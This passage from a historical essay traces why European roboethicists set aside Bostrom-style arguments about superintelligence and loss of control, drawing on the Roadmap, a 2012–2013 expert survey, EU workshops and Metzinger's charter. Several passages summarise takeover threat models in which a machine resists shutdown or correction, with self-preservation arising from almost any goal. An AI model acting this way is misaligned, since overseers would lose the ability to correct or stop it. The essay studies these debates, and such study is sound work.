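In the 2010 interview, Veruggio gave the same account of the Roadmap's scope, except that he now described the "purely hypothetic emergence" of human functions in robots rather than their "possible emergence". One adjective from someone speaking a second language would be weak evidence of a change of mind, but the rest of what he and Operto said in the interview supports it.

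Veruggio complained that the public learned about robotics from films, which encouraged irrational fears of disobedient and rebellious machines. He compared roboticists with the eighteenth-century scientists who had to free electricity and magnetism from magic. His list of legends included the claims that robots will rebel against humankind and that they can evolve into humans or "super-humans". He blamed film-makers and also his fellow roboticists, who he said often repeated such legends out of vanity or because it was fashionable to play the philosopher.

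He argued mainly against what he called the Pinocchio principle, the idea that engineers who reproduce human functions more and more perfectly will end up with a human being. He gave two reasons for rejecting it. The first was that an intelligence develops in a particular body and cannot be separated from it, and that human nature also depends on the relationships people form after birth. For the second, he quoted Galván, the theologian from the Sanremo symposium, who held that free will transcends time and space and that a machine therefore cannot imitate it.

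These are arguments against the claim that a robot could become a person, which Bostrom had not made. He and Veruggio both thought that an artificial mind would be unlike a human one. Veruggio saw this as a reason to stop telling stories about robots rebelling, since rebellion is human behavior, while Bostrom worried that such a mind might have no interest in human welfare.

Embodiment could support a better objection. If a machine without a human body and upbringing can never match human competence in the world, it will not become powerful enough to escape control, and the argument fails at an early step. Veruggio did not make this objection. In the same interview he repeated that robotics aims to surpass human intelligence, and he expected that the humanoids of the coming decades would often be "smarter and quicker" than the people they assisted.

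He also proposed a notation to prevent confusion. Humans would have intelligence and robots would have intelligence*, and the same star would mark a robot's emotions or any other property named after a human one. The notation would have exposed the difficulty, because the argument about loss of control works just as well for intelligence*. Bostrom's argument requires only a machine that plans well, and whether that machine is intelligent in the human sense doesn't affect whether people could switch it off.

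Veruggio rejected the legend of robot rebellion, but he still worried about controlling autonomous machines as an engineering problem. He said that people might have to limit robots' autonomy where the robots could cause harm. He also thought that learning algorithms made it inherently impossible to predict a robot's every decision with the required accuracy, which alarmed him most when the robots were armed. The argument that connects rebellion to the control problem, in which a machine resists control because of an ordinary objective, does not come up.

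### Handbook chapters and the "robot ideology"

Veruggio and Operto had meanwhile turned the Roadmap into a chapter for a large handbook of robotics, published in 2008. They again concentrated on the most evident and urgent problems and left deeper analysis to further studies. The references still included Kurzweil, Moravec, Joy and two books by Wiener, but no longer Bostrom or Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* In 2016 they published an updated version with Bekey, which left out Moravec too.

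Authors cut references for many reasons, including lack of space, so the missing names do not prove that anyone had considered and rejected Bostrom's argument. The Roadmap's ten-year period ended in 2016, two years after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was published. That would have been a natural time to reconsider what was premature, but the taxonomy in the new version was still based on the Roadmap.

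Newspapers had covered superintelligence so widely by December 2018 that it is hard to believe the roboethicists were unaware of the general subject. *Elementi di roboetica* (Operto 2018), an article for an Italian philosophy journal, does not discuss it, but has a section on what Operto calls the "robot ideology", a mixture of old myths, such as the Golem and Frankenstein, with the public's picture of real machines. She compares this to the way alchemy still influenced chemistry in the eighteenth century. The ideology includes the beliefs that robots "decide", feel emotions or develop as human beings do. Operto thinks it holds back public understanding and might prevent society from making the right choices.

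Operto also saw the image of the robot as an almost perfect rational being, which calculates rapidly and has no emotions to disturb it, as part of the ideology. She pointed out that everyday experience contradicts this image, because digital machines behave incomprehensibly, have bugs and break down when people most need them, and robots are much better at routine tasks than at unexpected situations. She was not addressing the alignment argument, but this is the most relevant thing any of the founders wrote about it. Omohundro's chess robot is such an ideal reasoner, and a machine that cannot cope with an unexpected obstacle on the road is unlikely to outwit its owners. However, Operto was describing the robots of 2018, and the alignment argument is about more capable successors.

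The denial that robots decide is less convincing, because Operto herself did not always keep to it. She reported that the Roadmap's editors and the ETHICBOTS researchers had jointly concluded that none of a learning robot's designers, manufacturers or users can precisely predict what it will do in a changeable human environment. She also asked whether the person or the self-driving car would have the final decision in a complex situation, and "who will control whom". If the car can have the final decision, it decides in some practical sense.

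Operto also returned to Cerqui's three attitudes. This time the researchers with a long-term view were those who ask whether the world, with all its serious problems, needs robots at all. "Long-term" no longer referred to the digital divide, but it still did not refer to loss of control. Operto even quoted from *Mind Children*, in which Moravec predicted that machines would overtake people. She used it for his observation that it is easy to make computers do well on intelligence tests but very hard to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old child.

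### General AI in the third drawer

Roboticists outside Italy adopted the founders' approach and often divided the field into three levels, with human ethics first and machine ethics second. They differed over the third. In *Roboethics: Fundamental Concepts and Future Prospects*, the Greek roboticist Spyros Tzafestas (2018) described the third level as mostly science fiction, though it opened up a wide range of future work. In *CLOTH manIpulation Learning from Demonstrations*, a set of slides for a European Research Council event, Torras (2018) defined it as an ethics that might emerge if robots became conscious.

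Carme Torras works at the Institut de Robòtica i Informàtica Industrial in Barcelona and also writes fiction. In a teachers' guide to one of her novels, she wrote that existing courses most often covered military robots, surgical robots and legal rules, along with "highly speculative issues" such as whether robots could have consciousness and morality. She thought that teachers were neglecting the practical concerns that engineers and ordinary people had about robot assistants.

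Her institute went further than the Italians by naming the problem. Its web page on roboethics, which dates from 2019 or later, describes a third line of research that covers robots' rights and how to protect human interests and values if general or strong AI emerges. General AI here means a system that can handle most intellectual tasks, as people can. The page describes this line as "more speculative" and the technology as "still far from reality". The institute therefore postponed the alignment problem itself, as well as questions about conscious robots. It recognised a possible threat to human interests and treated it separately on the grounds that it was far off.

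The same page uses alignment researchers' own word, describing machine ethics as research on how to ensure that the behaviour of robots is "aligned with human values", by programming moral codes into them or giving them a capacity for moral reasoning. It treats this as a separate line of research from general AI. Bostrom and Russell consider the two together, because they think a machine's values matter most when people can no longer overrule it.

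## Which Europeans did take the arguments up?

Several of the people who took the superintelligence argument most seriously worked in Europe. Bostrom, who is Swedish, wrote about it in Oxford. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter worked on formal definitions of intelligence in Lugano, less than 200 kilometres north of Genoa. Being European therefore does not explain why the roboethicists did not engage with the argument. They belonged to a different professional community from these researchers, and only a few people moved between the two.

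### Oxford, Cambridge and Lugano

Oxford University set up the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, the year EURON agreed to fund the Genoa workshop. Bostrom directed it until the university closed it in 2024. In December 2012 the institute held a conference on the risks of artificial general intelligence. The philosopher Vincent Müller, who recalled the event in *Risks of general artificial intelligence*, organised the academic side with Bostrom and several of the institute's research fellows. The speakers announced on the Logic List, a mailing list for logicians, included the founder of a robot company and a specialist in developmental robotics from Plymouth, as well as Bostrom.

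In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

In 2007, Legg and Hutter, working in Lugano, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their measure adds up the reward an agent can expect to earn in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to environments with short descriptions. The definition is precise, although nobody can calculate the score exactly. It does not depend on consciousness, free will or emotions, the three properties that the Roadmap's contributors associated with science fiction. Legg later wrote a doctoral thesis about superintelligent machines and co-founded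 the AI company DeepMind in London in 2010.

Elsewhere in Europe, interest seems to have depended more on individual professors. Olle Häggström, a statistician at Chalmers University in Gothenburg, wrote a book that covered the subject and in autumn 2017 ran a two-month visitors' programme on existential risk, with Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute as guest professor. In *On Tegmark's Life 3.0*, Häggström (2017) questioned the usual assurance that superhuman AI could not arrive within a few years. Its defenders said that they did not know how to build such a machine, that progress was hard work and that existing systems lacked common sense. Following Yudkowsky, Häggström replied that all this might still be true shortly before a breakthrough.

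In Germany, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger took up the dangers of advanced AI, and the Federation of German Scientists (VDW) published a position on general AI. The VDW's *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) responded to principles adopted in January 2017 and devoted a chapter to long-term problems.

There was still some geography in this. The two best-known institutes were both in Britain, which left the EU in 2020.

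### The survey of 2012 and 2013

Müller worked both at Bostrom's institute and at Anatolia College in Thessaloniki. He and Bostrom wanted to know how widely experts shared the concern about superintelligence, which some people ignored or considered science fiction. Between November 2012 and May 2013 they sent about 550 people a short questionnaire, described in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016). They asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They chose a new term because familiar ones, such as "singularity", would have associated the questionnaire with particular groups.

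| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median year for a 90% chance | Average probability of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, Thessaloniki 2011 | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| Participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence, Oxford 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
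| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

The last column adds the average probabilities that the experts gave to two outcomes, "on balance bad" and "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The 31% is therefore an average probability, not the share of experts who expected a bad outcome. For existential catastrophe alone, the average was 18% overall and 8% among the most cited authors.

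About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended a conference that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The largest group had come to Oxford because they thought AI researchers should return to the goal of general intelligence, and their answers brought the overall median forward to 2040. The two more technical groups were much less worried. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at Thessaloniki, refused to fill in what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied, but only three did so, too few to settle whether the sceptics had chosen not to take part.

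Even so, the most cited authors gave superintelligence an even chance of following within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, and put the chance of a bad long-run outcome at about one in five. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to gauge perceptions, not to make well-founded predictions.

Another result may help to explain the distance from roboethics. Respondents could choose any number of research approaches that might contribute most to such a machine. About 48% chose cognitive science, 40% artificial neural networks and 35% "embodied systems", but only 4% chose robotics. People who thought about superintelligence mostly did not expect it to come from a robotics laboratory, so they had little reason to seek out roboticists.

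Müller and Bostrom also cite older polls. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists in Britain and the United States about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered thought the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Some British computer scientists therefore knew of the question three decades before Veruggio coined the word "roboethics". At an anniversary conference at Dartmouth College in 2006, 41% of 123 participants thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% answered "never". The Roadmap's ten-year horizon, chosen the same year, was consistent with these views.

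### Did the two groups meet?

Müller often organised the meetings at which Europeans took up the arguments. From November 2011 to the end of 2014 he coordinated EUCog, a European network for research on artificial cognitive systems and robotics. The European Commission's cognitive systems and robotics unit funded the network, which had nearly 900 members. The project record for *EUCogIII* lists an EU contribution of just under €2 million. According to EUCog's *Social and Ethical Aspects of Cognitive Systems* (2013), the network co-sponsored the conference in Oxford in September 2013 at which Müller presented the survey. European robotics funds therefore helped to support a meeting where people discussed superintelligence.

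The call for that conference, on the PT-AI website, listed both "ethics of AI and robotics" and "super-intelligence" among its themes. The programme, PT-AI's *Philosophy and Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (2013), put both subjects in a session on morals chaired by Sandberg, where one speaker argued that autonomous machines need moral competence and Müller, speaking next, presented the survey. Russell gave a keynote, and so did Floridi, whose "mind-less morality" the Roadmap had summarised. Bryson chaired another session. But Veruggio, Operto, Tamburrini and Capurro do not appear on the programme.

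A month later the network met near Brighton to discuss the social and ethical aspects of its own research, with Müller as co-organiser. The announcement mentioned jobs, care robots, driverless cars, drones, privacy and hacking. Winfield gave a talk on the second day. Two years earlier he had written that robots cannot be ethical. In a note on the talk, Winfield (2013) said he had completely changed his mind and now thought a minimally ethical robot was possible. EUCog's reference list for the talk includes standard works on machine ethics but nothing by Bostrom, Omohundro or Yudkowsky. On this evidence, Winfield moved from roboethics to machine ethics without engaging with the argument about control.

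Müller also chaired the group on ethical, legal and socio-economic issues at euRobotics, the European robotics association. Its three sessions in Edinburgh in March 2017 brought together Winfield, Commission officials, a member of the European Parliament and one of the Parliament's policy analysts. The first was titled "Should society be afraid of robots?", which might have led to discussion of superintelligence. According to the programme in euRobotics' *Workshops ERF 2017*, the speakers discussed topics such as drone certification, liability and retraining for workers.

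In his editorial for *Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller wrote that superintelligence would more likely turn out extremely good or extremely bad for humanity than something in between. His later Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, covers both machine ethics and superintelligence. Yet the programmes he helped put together mostly kept to each audience's usual subject. Programmes don't record conversations, so people may well have discussed superintelligence informally in Edinburgh.

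The Italian founders seem to have been one step further away. Robohub, a robotics news site, reported that Operto sat on a panel in 2015 with Winfield and Andrea Bertolini. Bertolini was a lawyer at Sant'Anna in Pisa, a school that had been a partner in the Sanremo symposium, and the legal contact for Müller's group at euRobotics. Operto shared a platform with two people who knew Müller, Bostrom's co-author, but this does not show that the argument reached her through them.

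Bryson came closer to taking up the arguments when she spoke at a July 2017 meeting on AI safety alongside Bostrom and a researcher from the Cambridge centre. The meeting was held by the APPG for Future Generations, a cross-party group linked to the British Parliament. Rees chaired it, according to the group's notice, *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*.

### The argument reaches the European Parliament

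On 19 October 2017 the European Parliament's panel for science and technology assessment (STOA) held a workshop in Brussels on whether it is rational to be optimistic about AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker lectured on human progress, and four speakers responded. *Is it rational to be optimistic about artificial intelligence?* (Boucher and Lawrie, 2017) summarises their positions for the Parliament. Häggström argued that even a small and poorly understood chance of disaster deserved attention because so much was at stake. Miles Brundage, from Bostrom's institute, wanted people to shape the technology carefully. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, said that AI would never have the general intelligence needed to threaten humanity. Metzinger proposed replacing the quarrel between optimists and pessimists with rational risk management.

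Häggström's own account is angrier. He says that about twenty minutes after he had explained that self-preservation can follow from almost any goal, Pinker asked why anyone would be stupid enough to program a machine to preserve itself at all costs. Pinker also worried that the public, already burdened with nuclear weapons and climate change, might give up if told of another threat. Häggström did not think this justified keeping quiet about a danger that might be real. He was a party to the dispute, but the exchange suggests that stating the argument in person was not enough to get an answer to it.

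The Parliament published the four speakers' papers in March 2018 under the title *Should we fear artificial intelligence?* Bentley argued that developers would have to test an intelligent machine on every likely combination of circumstances. A machine with 100 inputs, each with ten possible values, would need 10¹⁰⁰ tests. Häggström replied that all engineers make do with partial testing. One could add that if nobody can test such a machine properly, that is a reason to be careful with it and does not show that nobody will build it. Häggström called the collection "spectacularly uneven", praising Metzinger's and Brundage's chapters and condemning Bentley's, while Pinker recommended Bentley's in particular. *New collection asks if we should fear artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2018) presented all four as a starting point for debate.

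### Metzinger's charter

Metzinger developed his lecture into a proposal for a global AI charter, beginning with a European one. In *Fifteen Recommendations*, Metzinger (2018) called for binding worldwide safety standards, arguing that research would otherwise move to countries with lax rules. He also wanted the EU to ban research on offensive autonomous weapons within its borders, share the gains from automation fairly and train more ethicists.

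His most unusual recommendation was a ban on research that aims to create, or risks creating, "synthetic phenomenology", meaning conscious experience in a machine. A conscious machine might suffer, and people could copy it in enormous numbers. In a later and much longer version, *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, Metzinger argued that nobody has a good theory of consciousness, or a theory of suffering that would apply to any hardware. The risk of an "explosion" of suffering is therefore incalculable, and he thought it unethical to take such a large risk without being able to calculate it. He concluded that the ban should be global and last until 2050.

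The ban is also hard to apply, because officials would have to decide which projects risk creating consciousness without a theory of what produces it. Alongside the ban, Metzinger wanted the EU to fund computational models of consciousness and suffering, and it is not obvious when modelling them would become creating them.

None of the fifteen recommendations mentions superintelligence or loss of control. The longer version comes nearest, in a passage on when researchers should abandon a line of work. One of Metzinger's examples is work that might lead to systems that improve themselves explosively and are "not reliably aligned with human values". The charter gave far more space to what people might owe to conscious machines, a question the Roadmap had postponed, than to the danger Bostrom had described.

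Metzinger wrote that it would not be intellectually honest to assume that most of his goals could be achieved, and he counted a European ban on synthetic phenomenology among the doubtful ones. He also complained that political institutions typically dismiss such risks as "mere science fiction".

The EU's research commissioner, Carlos Moedas, used much the same phrase when he addressed STOA in November 2017, a month after the workshop. He told the panel that thinking machines posed no threat to human existence and that alarmist reporting risked confusing science with science fiction, according to Science|Business' *Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He expected there would be time later to act against abuses. In June 2018 the Commission nevertheless appointed Metzinger and Tallinn to its expert group.

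## Why did roboethics keep to people, robots and the next ten years?

Veruggio and his colleagues said they limited their subject because they thought they could foresee about ten years of robotics and because they found other problems more urgent. They did not say why they left out loss of control in particular, so any fuller explanation is partly inference.

At first, roboethicists considered the danger plausible. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio began his account of the debate with Joseph Rotblat, a nuclear physicist and Nobel Peace Prize winner who had repeatedly warned about thinking computers and self-replicating robots, and then moved to Joy's essay on technologies that might endanger the human species. Veruggio called such questions "plausible and justified", though he thought they were sometimes put too dramatically. He then turned to what roboticists already knew: some robots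 helped with scientific and humanitarian work, and "intelligent" weapons killed people.

A year later, the Roadmap predicted that in the 21st century humanity would live with "the first alien intelligence" it had ever met. It also reported that the public was already asking whether robots could be dangerous for humankind. It is odd that Veruggio and the other contributors moved on from this so quickly.

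### Engineers and their machines

Veruggio began his career in industrial automation. According to Pransky, he designed fail-safe control systems from 1980 to 1983 and worked on the automation of Italian railway stations. In a fail-safe system, a fault leaves the machine in a safe state. For example, a signal turns red if its wiring breaks. An engineer with this background may think of danger as the result of a part failing. In the alignment argument, no part fails, and the machine resists correction because it works well. This explanation is speculation about how one man thought, though it fits the Roadmap's black boxes and fault-tolerance standards.

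The robots of the time also gave their makers little reason to fear being outwitted. Mitsubishi introduced a household robot called Wakamaru in 2005 at $14,500, sold very few and stopped making it after three months. Prescott, Epton and colleagues described this in *Robot Companions For Citizens*, a report on a European pilot project that started in May 2011. The colleagues included Dario, the Pisa roboticist who had helped to found roboethics. They judged that general-purpose household robots were still "some way off". They also assumed that many important problems cannot be solved with information alone and require a body that can act. For example, a computer cannot lift an old man out of the bath, however clever it is. People who think this way will look for power in machines that can move and lift things, and may overlook a program that could persuade or pay others to act for it.

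Torras, who worked in the field, made a similar diagnosis in *Ethics of Social Robotics*. She observed that most work on the ethics of social robots considered only the robot and its user, or sometimes a caregiver, and neglected society as a whole. She thought this was because most of the authors were the robotics researchers who designed the experiments. She did not count papers, but she knew the field well. Her explanation accounts better for the focus on people and robots than for the focus on the next ten years.

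Some robot builders did make bold forecasts, however. Moravec predicted that machines would overtake people. Veruggio wrote in *Model behaviour*, a short magazine column, that once machines could think, reason and interact more with their environment, "we will lose our advantage over them". This is a premise of the alignment argument, but he applied it to jobs, where he expected machines to work faster and more accurately than any person.

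The focus on physical robots has lasted. In *A Roadmap for Responsible Robotics*, Araiza-Illan, Baum and colleagues (2025) reported on a seminar held in September 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. They defined a robot as first and foremost a physical machine, which excluded large language models. This was sensible, since they wanted to add to the debate about responsible AI rather than repeat it. They even discussed switching robots off, and pointed out that, unlike a deleted app, a robot that has been switched off still affects the space it stands in. This concern differs from Russell's, which was about a machine that nobody can stop.

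### The wish for public trust

The founders wanted roboticists to discuss ethics before a disaster forced them to, as one had forced nuclear physicists. Operto gave the same account to the Fondazione Bassetti, an Italian foundation concerned with responsibility in innovation.

Veruggio also feared that legends about robots would harm research. In the 2010 interview, he and Operto discussed the risk that such stories would make traditional cultures suspicious and lead them to obstruct the most advanced robotics. It is an inference, but a fairly natural one, that this fear made him reluctant to discuss loss of control, since someone trying to calm the public has little reason to bring up human extinction.

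This motive also appeared outside Italy, and it lasted. In Britain, *Ethical Governance is essential to building Trust in Robotics and AI Systems* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2018) still presented public trust as the main benefit of good governance.

But the founders' favourite example, nuclear physics, could have led them the other way, because physicists did not win respect by keeping quiet about the worst case. The Roadmap quotes the 1955 manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, which warned that nuclear weapons threatened "the continued existence of mankind", and describes the Pugwash conferences that followed. Veruggio did not speak for industry, either. He complained that if roboticists stayed out of politics, the interests of multinational corporations would determine how robotics developed. He also talked constantly about robots that kill, which was unlikely to reassure people.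 The wish for trust probably affected which fears he thought respectable, but it did not make him avoid frightening subjects altogether.

### What the Commission asked for

The European Union's Sixth Framework Programme for research funding, which was running when EURON funded the Genoa workshop, required all research to comply with fundamental ethical principles under Article 3. Every proposal that raised ethical issues needed a section on its methods, objectives and the possible implications of its results. The Commission also encouraged large projects and research networks to include people who would study the ethical impact of the work. Veruggio quoted these rules at length in 2005, before the workshop met, and the Roadmap repeated them.

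The Commission's examples of ethical implications included dignity, privacy, autonomy, biodiversity and animal welfare. Applicants could have raised loss of control under "possible implications of the results", but the questions were about their own projects. A danger that might come from a whole field's progress over several decades is hard to describe on a form about one project, and no single team would feel responsible for reporting it.

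The later competition for large grants worked in a similar way. The project that Prescott and colleagues described was one of six pilots competing for two ten-year grants. Its applicants needed a social problem that the Commission would recognise, and they chose ageing. They expected the share of Europeans aged 65 or over to rise from 17% in 2010 to 30% by 2060. Forty-eight experts from different disciplines worked on the social side of the project and gave a good deal of thought to dignity, loneliness and help with washing.

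The dates are a reason not to give funding too much weight as an explanation. Veruggio had already coined and defined "roboethics" and held the Sanremo symposium before EURON's grant came in 2005. The Commission also paid for Müller's EUCog network, which helped to sponsor a conference with superintelligence on its programme. European funders rewarded work on care robots and data protection, but this evidence does not support the stronger claim that they discouraged work on superintelligence.

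### Looking for a responsible person

The founders borrowed much of their ethics from other fields. Roadmap contributors liked the word "roboethics" partly because it recalls "bioethics". The Roadmap lists pages of existing rules, from the Nuremberg Code on medical experiments to EU directives on personal data and implantable medical devices. In *Model behaviour*, Veruggio suggested that the first guidelines for robotics could simply apply the precautionary principle and the codes of professional organisations.

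The ETHICBOTS researchers had a more careful method, which Veruggio summarised in the 2010 interview. They picked a case, such as a learning robot or a surgical robot, and analysed its risks, stability and predictability. Then they set out what Europeans could be assumed to agree on, using the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and similar documents, and compared the results with existing regulations. This works well when there is a machine to describe and a rule to compare it with, but neither existed for superintelligent systems.

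The same habits affected how roboethicists thought about autonomy. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine learns from experience, its programmer may be unable to foresee what it will do, so nobody can fairly be blamed. Dante Marino and Tamburrini replied in the 2006 journal issue on robotics that Capurro describes in his survey. They agreed that there are limits to predicting what a learning robot will do, and considered how to assign liability given those limits. Parents, for example, can be liable for harm their child does if they failed to supervise the child properly. This was among the most sophisticated work in the field on machines that escape their makers' foresight, and it was about who should answer for the damage afterwards.

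Veruggio gave a philosophical reason for keeping to people. In *Model behaviour* he wrote that ethics requires a person with free will and the freedom to act, which a robot does not have. Roboethics must therefore be the ethics of designers and users. This makes sense if the only question is who can be moral or immoral. But people also need to guard against harm from things without free will, as engineers do when they build dams against floods.

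Professional ethics may also have made roboticists cautious about discussing the distant future. The Roadmap reproduces an American code that requires engineers to work only in their areas of competence and to make only objective and truthful public statements. A roboticist who took these rules seriously would hesitate to describe a machine that nobody knew how to build. This explanation is a guess, since none of the founders gave it as a reason.

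The Roadmap's contributors knew of people who studied the dangers of a technology in advance. The Roadmap recommends the Centre for Responsible Nanotechnology, an organisation concerned with molecular manufacturing. That technology did not exist in 2006 and was still mostly theoretical, but the Roadmap describes the Centre without suggesting that its subject was premature.

### Other work to do

The simplest explanation is that roboethicists were busy with more immediate problems. Armies were buying robots, surgeons were operating with them, and companies hoped to sell them to families. In the 2010 interview, Veruggio mentioned a $160 billion American military research and development programme. He also said that before discussing robots' rights, people should ensure that everyone on earth has human rights. He might well have said the same about other speculative subjects.

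This explanation has the most support in the documents, because the Roadmap itself gives it. But the Roadmap also says that robotics, unlike other sciences, had not yet faced any practical ethical cases or dramatic situations. Much of the urgent work in 2006 was therefore urgent because people expected problems that had not yet occurred.

Being busy also explains roboethicists' priorities better than their omissions. The Roadmap had room for a paragraph on Bostrom's argument, since its 42 pages include entries on robotic art and robot toys and a mention of sexual robots.

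### Few acquaintances

The founders moved in different circles from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which probably made it easier to ignore the two men's arguments than if they had heard them in person. The Genoa organisers also favoured people from earlier meetings, so the group tended to stay the same.

Still, roboethicists encountered the fear of dangerous machines in several ways. In the 2006 journal issue that carried Veruggio and Operto's article, Brian Duffy, who worked on social robots, mentioned the fear that machines would cause the extinction of mankind. Arkin spoke at the 2008 conference in Memphis where Omohundro presented his argument. Capurro later added to his survey a link to a January 2015 news story about scientists warning against an AI takeover. Veruggio is listed on the *Advisory Board* page of the Lifeboat Foundation, an American organisation concerned with threats to human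 survival, though this proves little about what he read or discussed. Together, these connections make it hard to believe that roboethicists ignored the argument only because they had not heard of it. They seem to have had no colleague who considered it part of their work.

### Did Americans choose differently?

American robot ethics of the same period was mostly similar, so being European probably doesn't explain why roboethics ignored superintelligence. In *Robot Ethics: A Crash Course* (2011), Patrick Lin previewed a survey he had written with Keith Abney and Bekey. They sorted the ethical and social issues into three groups: safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact. An Italian roboethicist could have used the same headings. "Safety and errors" might include a machine that people cannot stop, but "errors" suggests the kind of faults that worried Veruggio. In 2012 the three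 men published a collection, *Robot Ethics*, with MIT Press.

The two groups shared some of the same people, which makes finding the same omission on both sides of the Atlantic less impressive. Bekey belonged to the IEEE's roboethics committee and later wrote a handbook chapter with Veruggio and Operto. The MIT collection ended with an essay that Veruggio helped to write. It distinguished several meanings of "robot ethics", the most distant of which concerned robots that consciously choose their own morality, which was again the question of moral agency.

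Japanese roboticists offer a slightly more independent case. In February 2004, a month after the Sanremo symposium, participants in a robot fair in Fukuoka issued a World Robot Declaration. They expected the next generation of robots to be partners that live alongside people, help them physically and psychologically, and contribute to a safe and peaceful society. They also called for standards to make robots more acceptable to the public. According to the Roadmap, traditional Japanese stories do not include rebellious machines, so roboticists did not need to fear a Frankenstein story to leave out loss of control.

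EU research rules and the Charter of Fundamental Rights cannot explain what Americans or Japanese did. Training in robotics, a supply of practical problems and the habits of professional ethics existed in Europe, the United States and Japan, so they are more likely causes. But the same result can have different causes in different places. Lin, Bekey and Abney wrote a report on military robots for the US Office of Naval Research in 2008, and American funders may have directed attention to military robots much as European funders directed it to robots in care homes.

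The one real difference was that American AI researchers held a meeting to discuss the long-term future of AI, which the Italian founders of roboethics never did. A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main American society in the field, met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. Its members considered an intelligence explosion and the large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. They were on the whole sceptical about both, and reached much the same conclusion as Veruggio.

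Geography therefore explains rather little about why European roboethics did not engage with superintelligence. On each continent, the people who thought about superintelligence mostly studied intelligence in general, while those who thought about robots mostly had particular robots in mind.

### Armed robots

Roboethicists did treat one kind of loss of control as urgent. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, had been warning about autonomous weapons since 2007. In 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Asaro, the philosopher Robert Sparrow and Jürgen Altmann, a physicist in Dortmund who worked on disarmament. Tamburrini later joined. In 2013 the committee helped launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which called for a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision.

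Veruggio had already set out several of the arguments in the 2010 interview. Robots could not recognise people well enough to tell a soldier from a bystander. All software has bugs, and a bug is more serious in a weapon than in a word processor. An enemy could hack a robot and turn it against its owners. He would still have objected if engineers had solved all these problems. In a civilised society, he said, only human beings may decide the fate of other human beings, because only they have moral responsibility. He also said that no country should give a robot a licence to kill without an international debate.

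The ETHICBOTS researchers ranked people above robots, but they did not think ethics required a person to approve every robot action, because waiting for approval could delay a response and make a situation more dangerous. They also recommended a systematic ethical evaluation of any robot allowed to override a human decision.

Roboethicists also disagreed among themselves. Arkin thought that robots might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened or angry soldiers do, and he worked on software to restrain such robots. Sharkey doubted that the software could make the judgements those laws require.

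Unlike the superintelligence in Bostrom's argument, the weapon in the campaigners' main scenario does not resist being switched off. People hand over a decision that they could have kept, and a treaty could solve the problem if governments obeyed it. Altmann came closer to describing a situation that nobody could stop when he and Frank Sauer argued in a 2017 article that autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to each other so quickly that a crisis would turn into a war before anyone intervened. Even there, the danger comes from the speed and interaction of the two systems, and does not require either machine to have a reason to defeat its owners.

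The campaign against autonomous weapons makes it less convincing that the field avoided frightening subjects or waited for a disaster, since the campaign's members wanted to ban most of these weapons before anyone had built them. They could do so because the subject suited their methods. They could address governments and apply the laws of war, and an officer or a minister could refuse to delegate the decision to a machine. So the search for a responsible person seems to me to explain the field's limits better than the ten-year horizon does.

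Researchers from the two circles did agree on autonomous weapons, because people could support a treaty banning them whether they feared superintelligence or thought it a distraction. In July 2015, Russell, Hawking and Musk were among those who signed an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

### What "long-term" can mean

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, later argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that researchers in near-term and long-term AI ethics should not treat each other as rivals, because many of their problems are connected. Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), objected to the labels themselves. They thought people used them for four separate matters: how advanced the technology is, how long its effects last, how certain those effects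 are and how extreme they could be.

Their distinction clears up a confusion in roboethics. The table applies it to three concerns that roboethicists either discussed or left out.

| Concern | Technology | Duration of effects | Certainty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital divide between rich and poor countries | Existing robots | Generations | Fairly high | Lasting poverty |
| Weapons that choose their own targets | Somewhat beyond the robots of 2006 | Possibly long | Disputed | A war nobody intended |
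| Superintelligence that escapes control | Far beyond existing systems | Permanent | Very low | Human extinction |

Cerqui's long-term questions were about lasting effects, whereas Bostrom's readers use "long-term" for technology that does not exist yet and might do extreme harm. The roboethicists who worried about poorer countries were long-term thinkers only in Cerqui's sense.

The papers contain arguments about how to describe the field, but none of them measured the division by counting how many researchers belong to each side or how often the two sides cite each other. They also concern the AI ethics of the late 2010s, when both groups already had institutes and money, so we can't learn from them what happened in Genoa in 2006.

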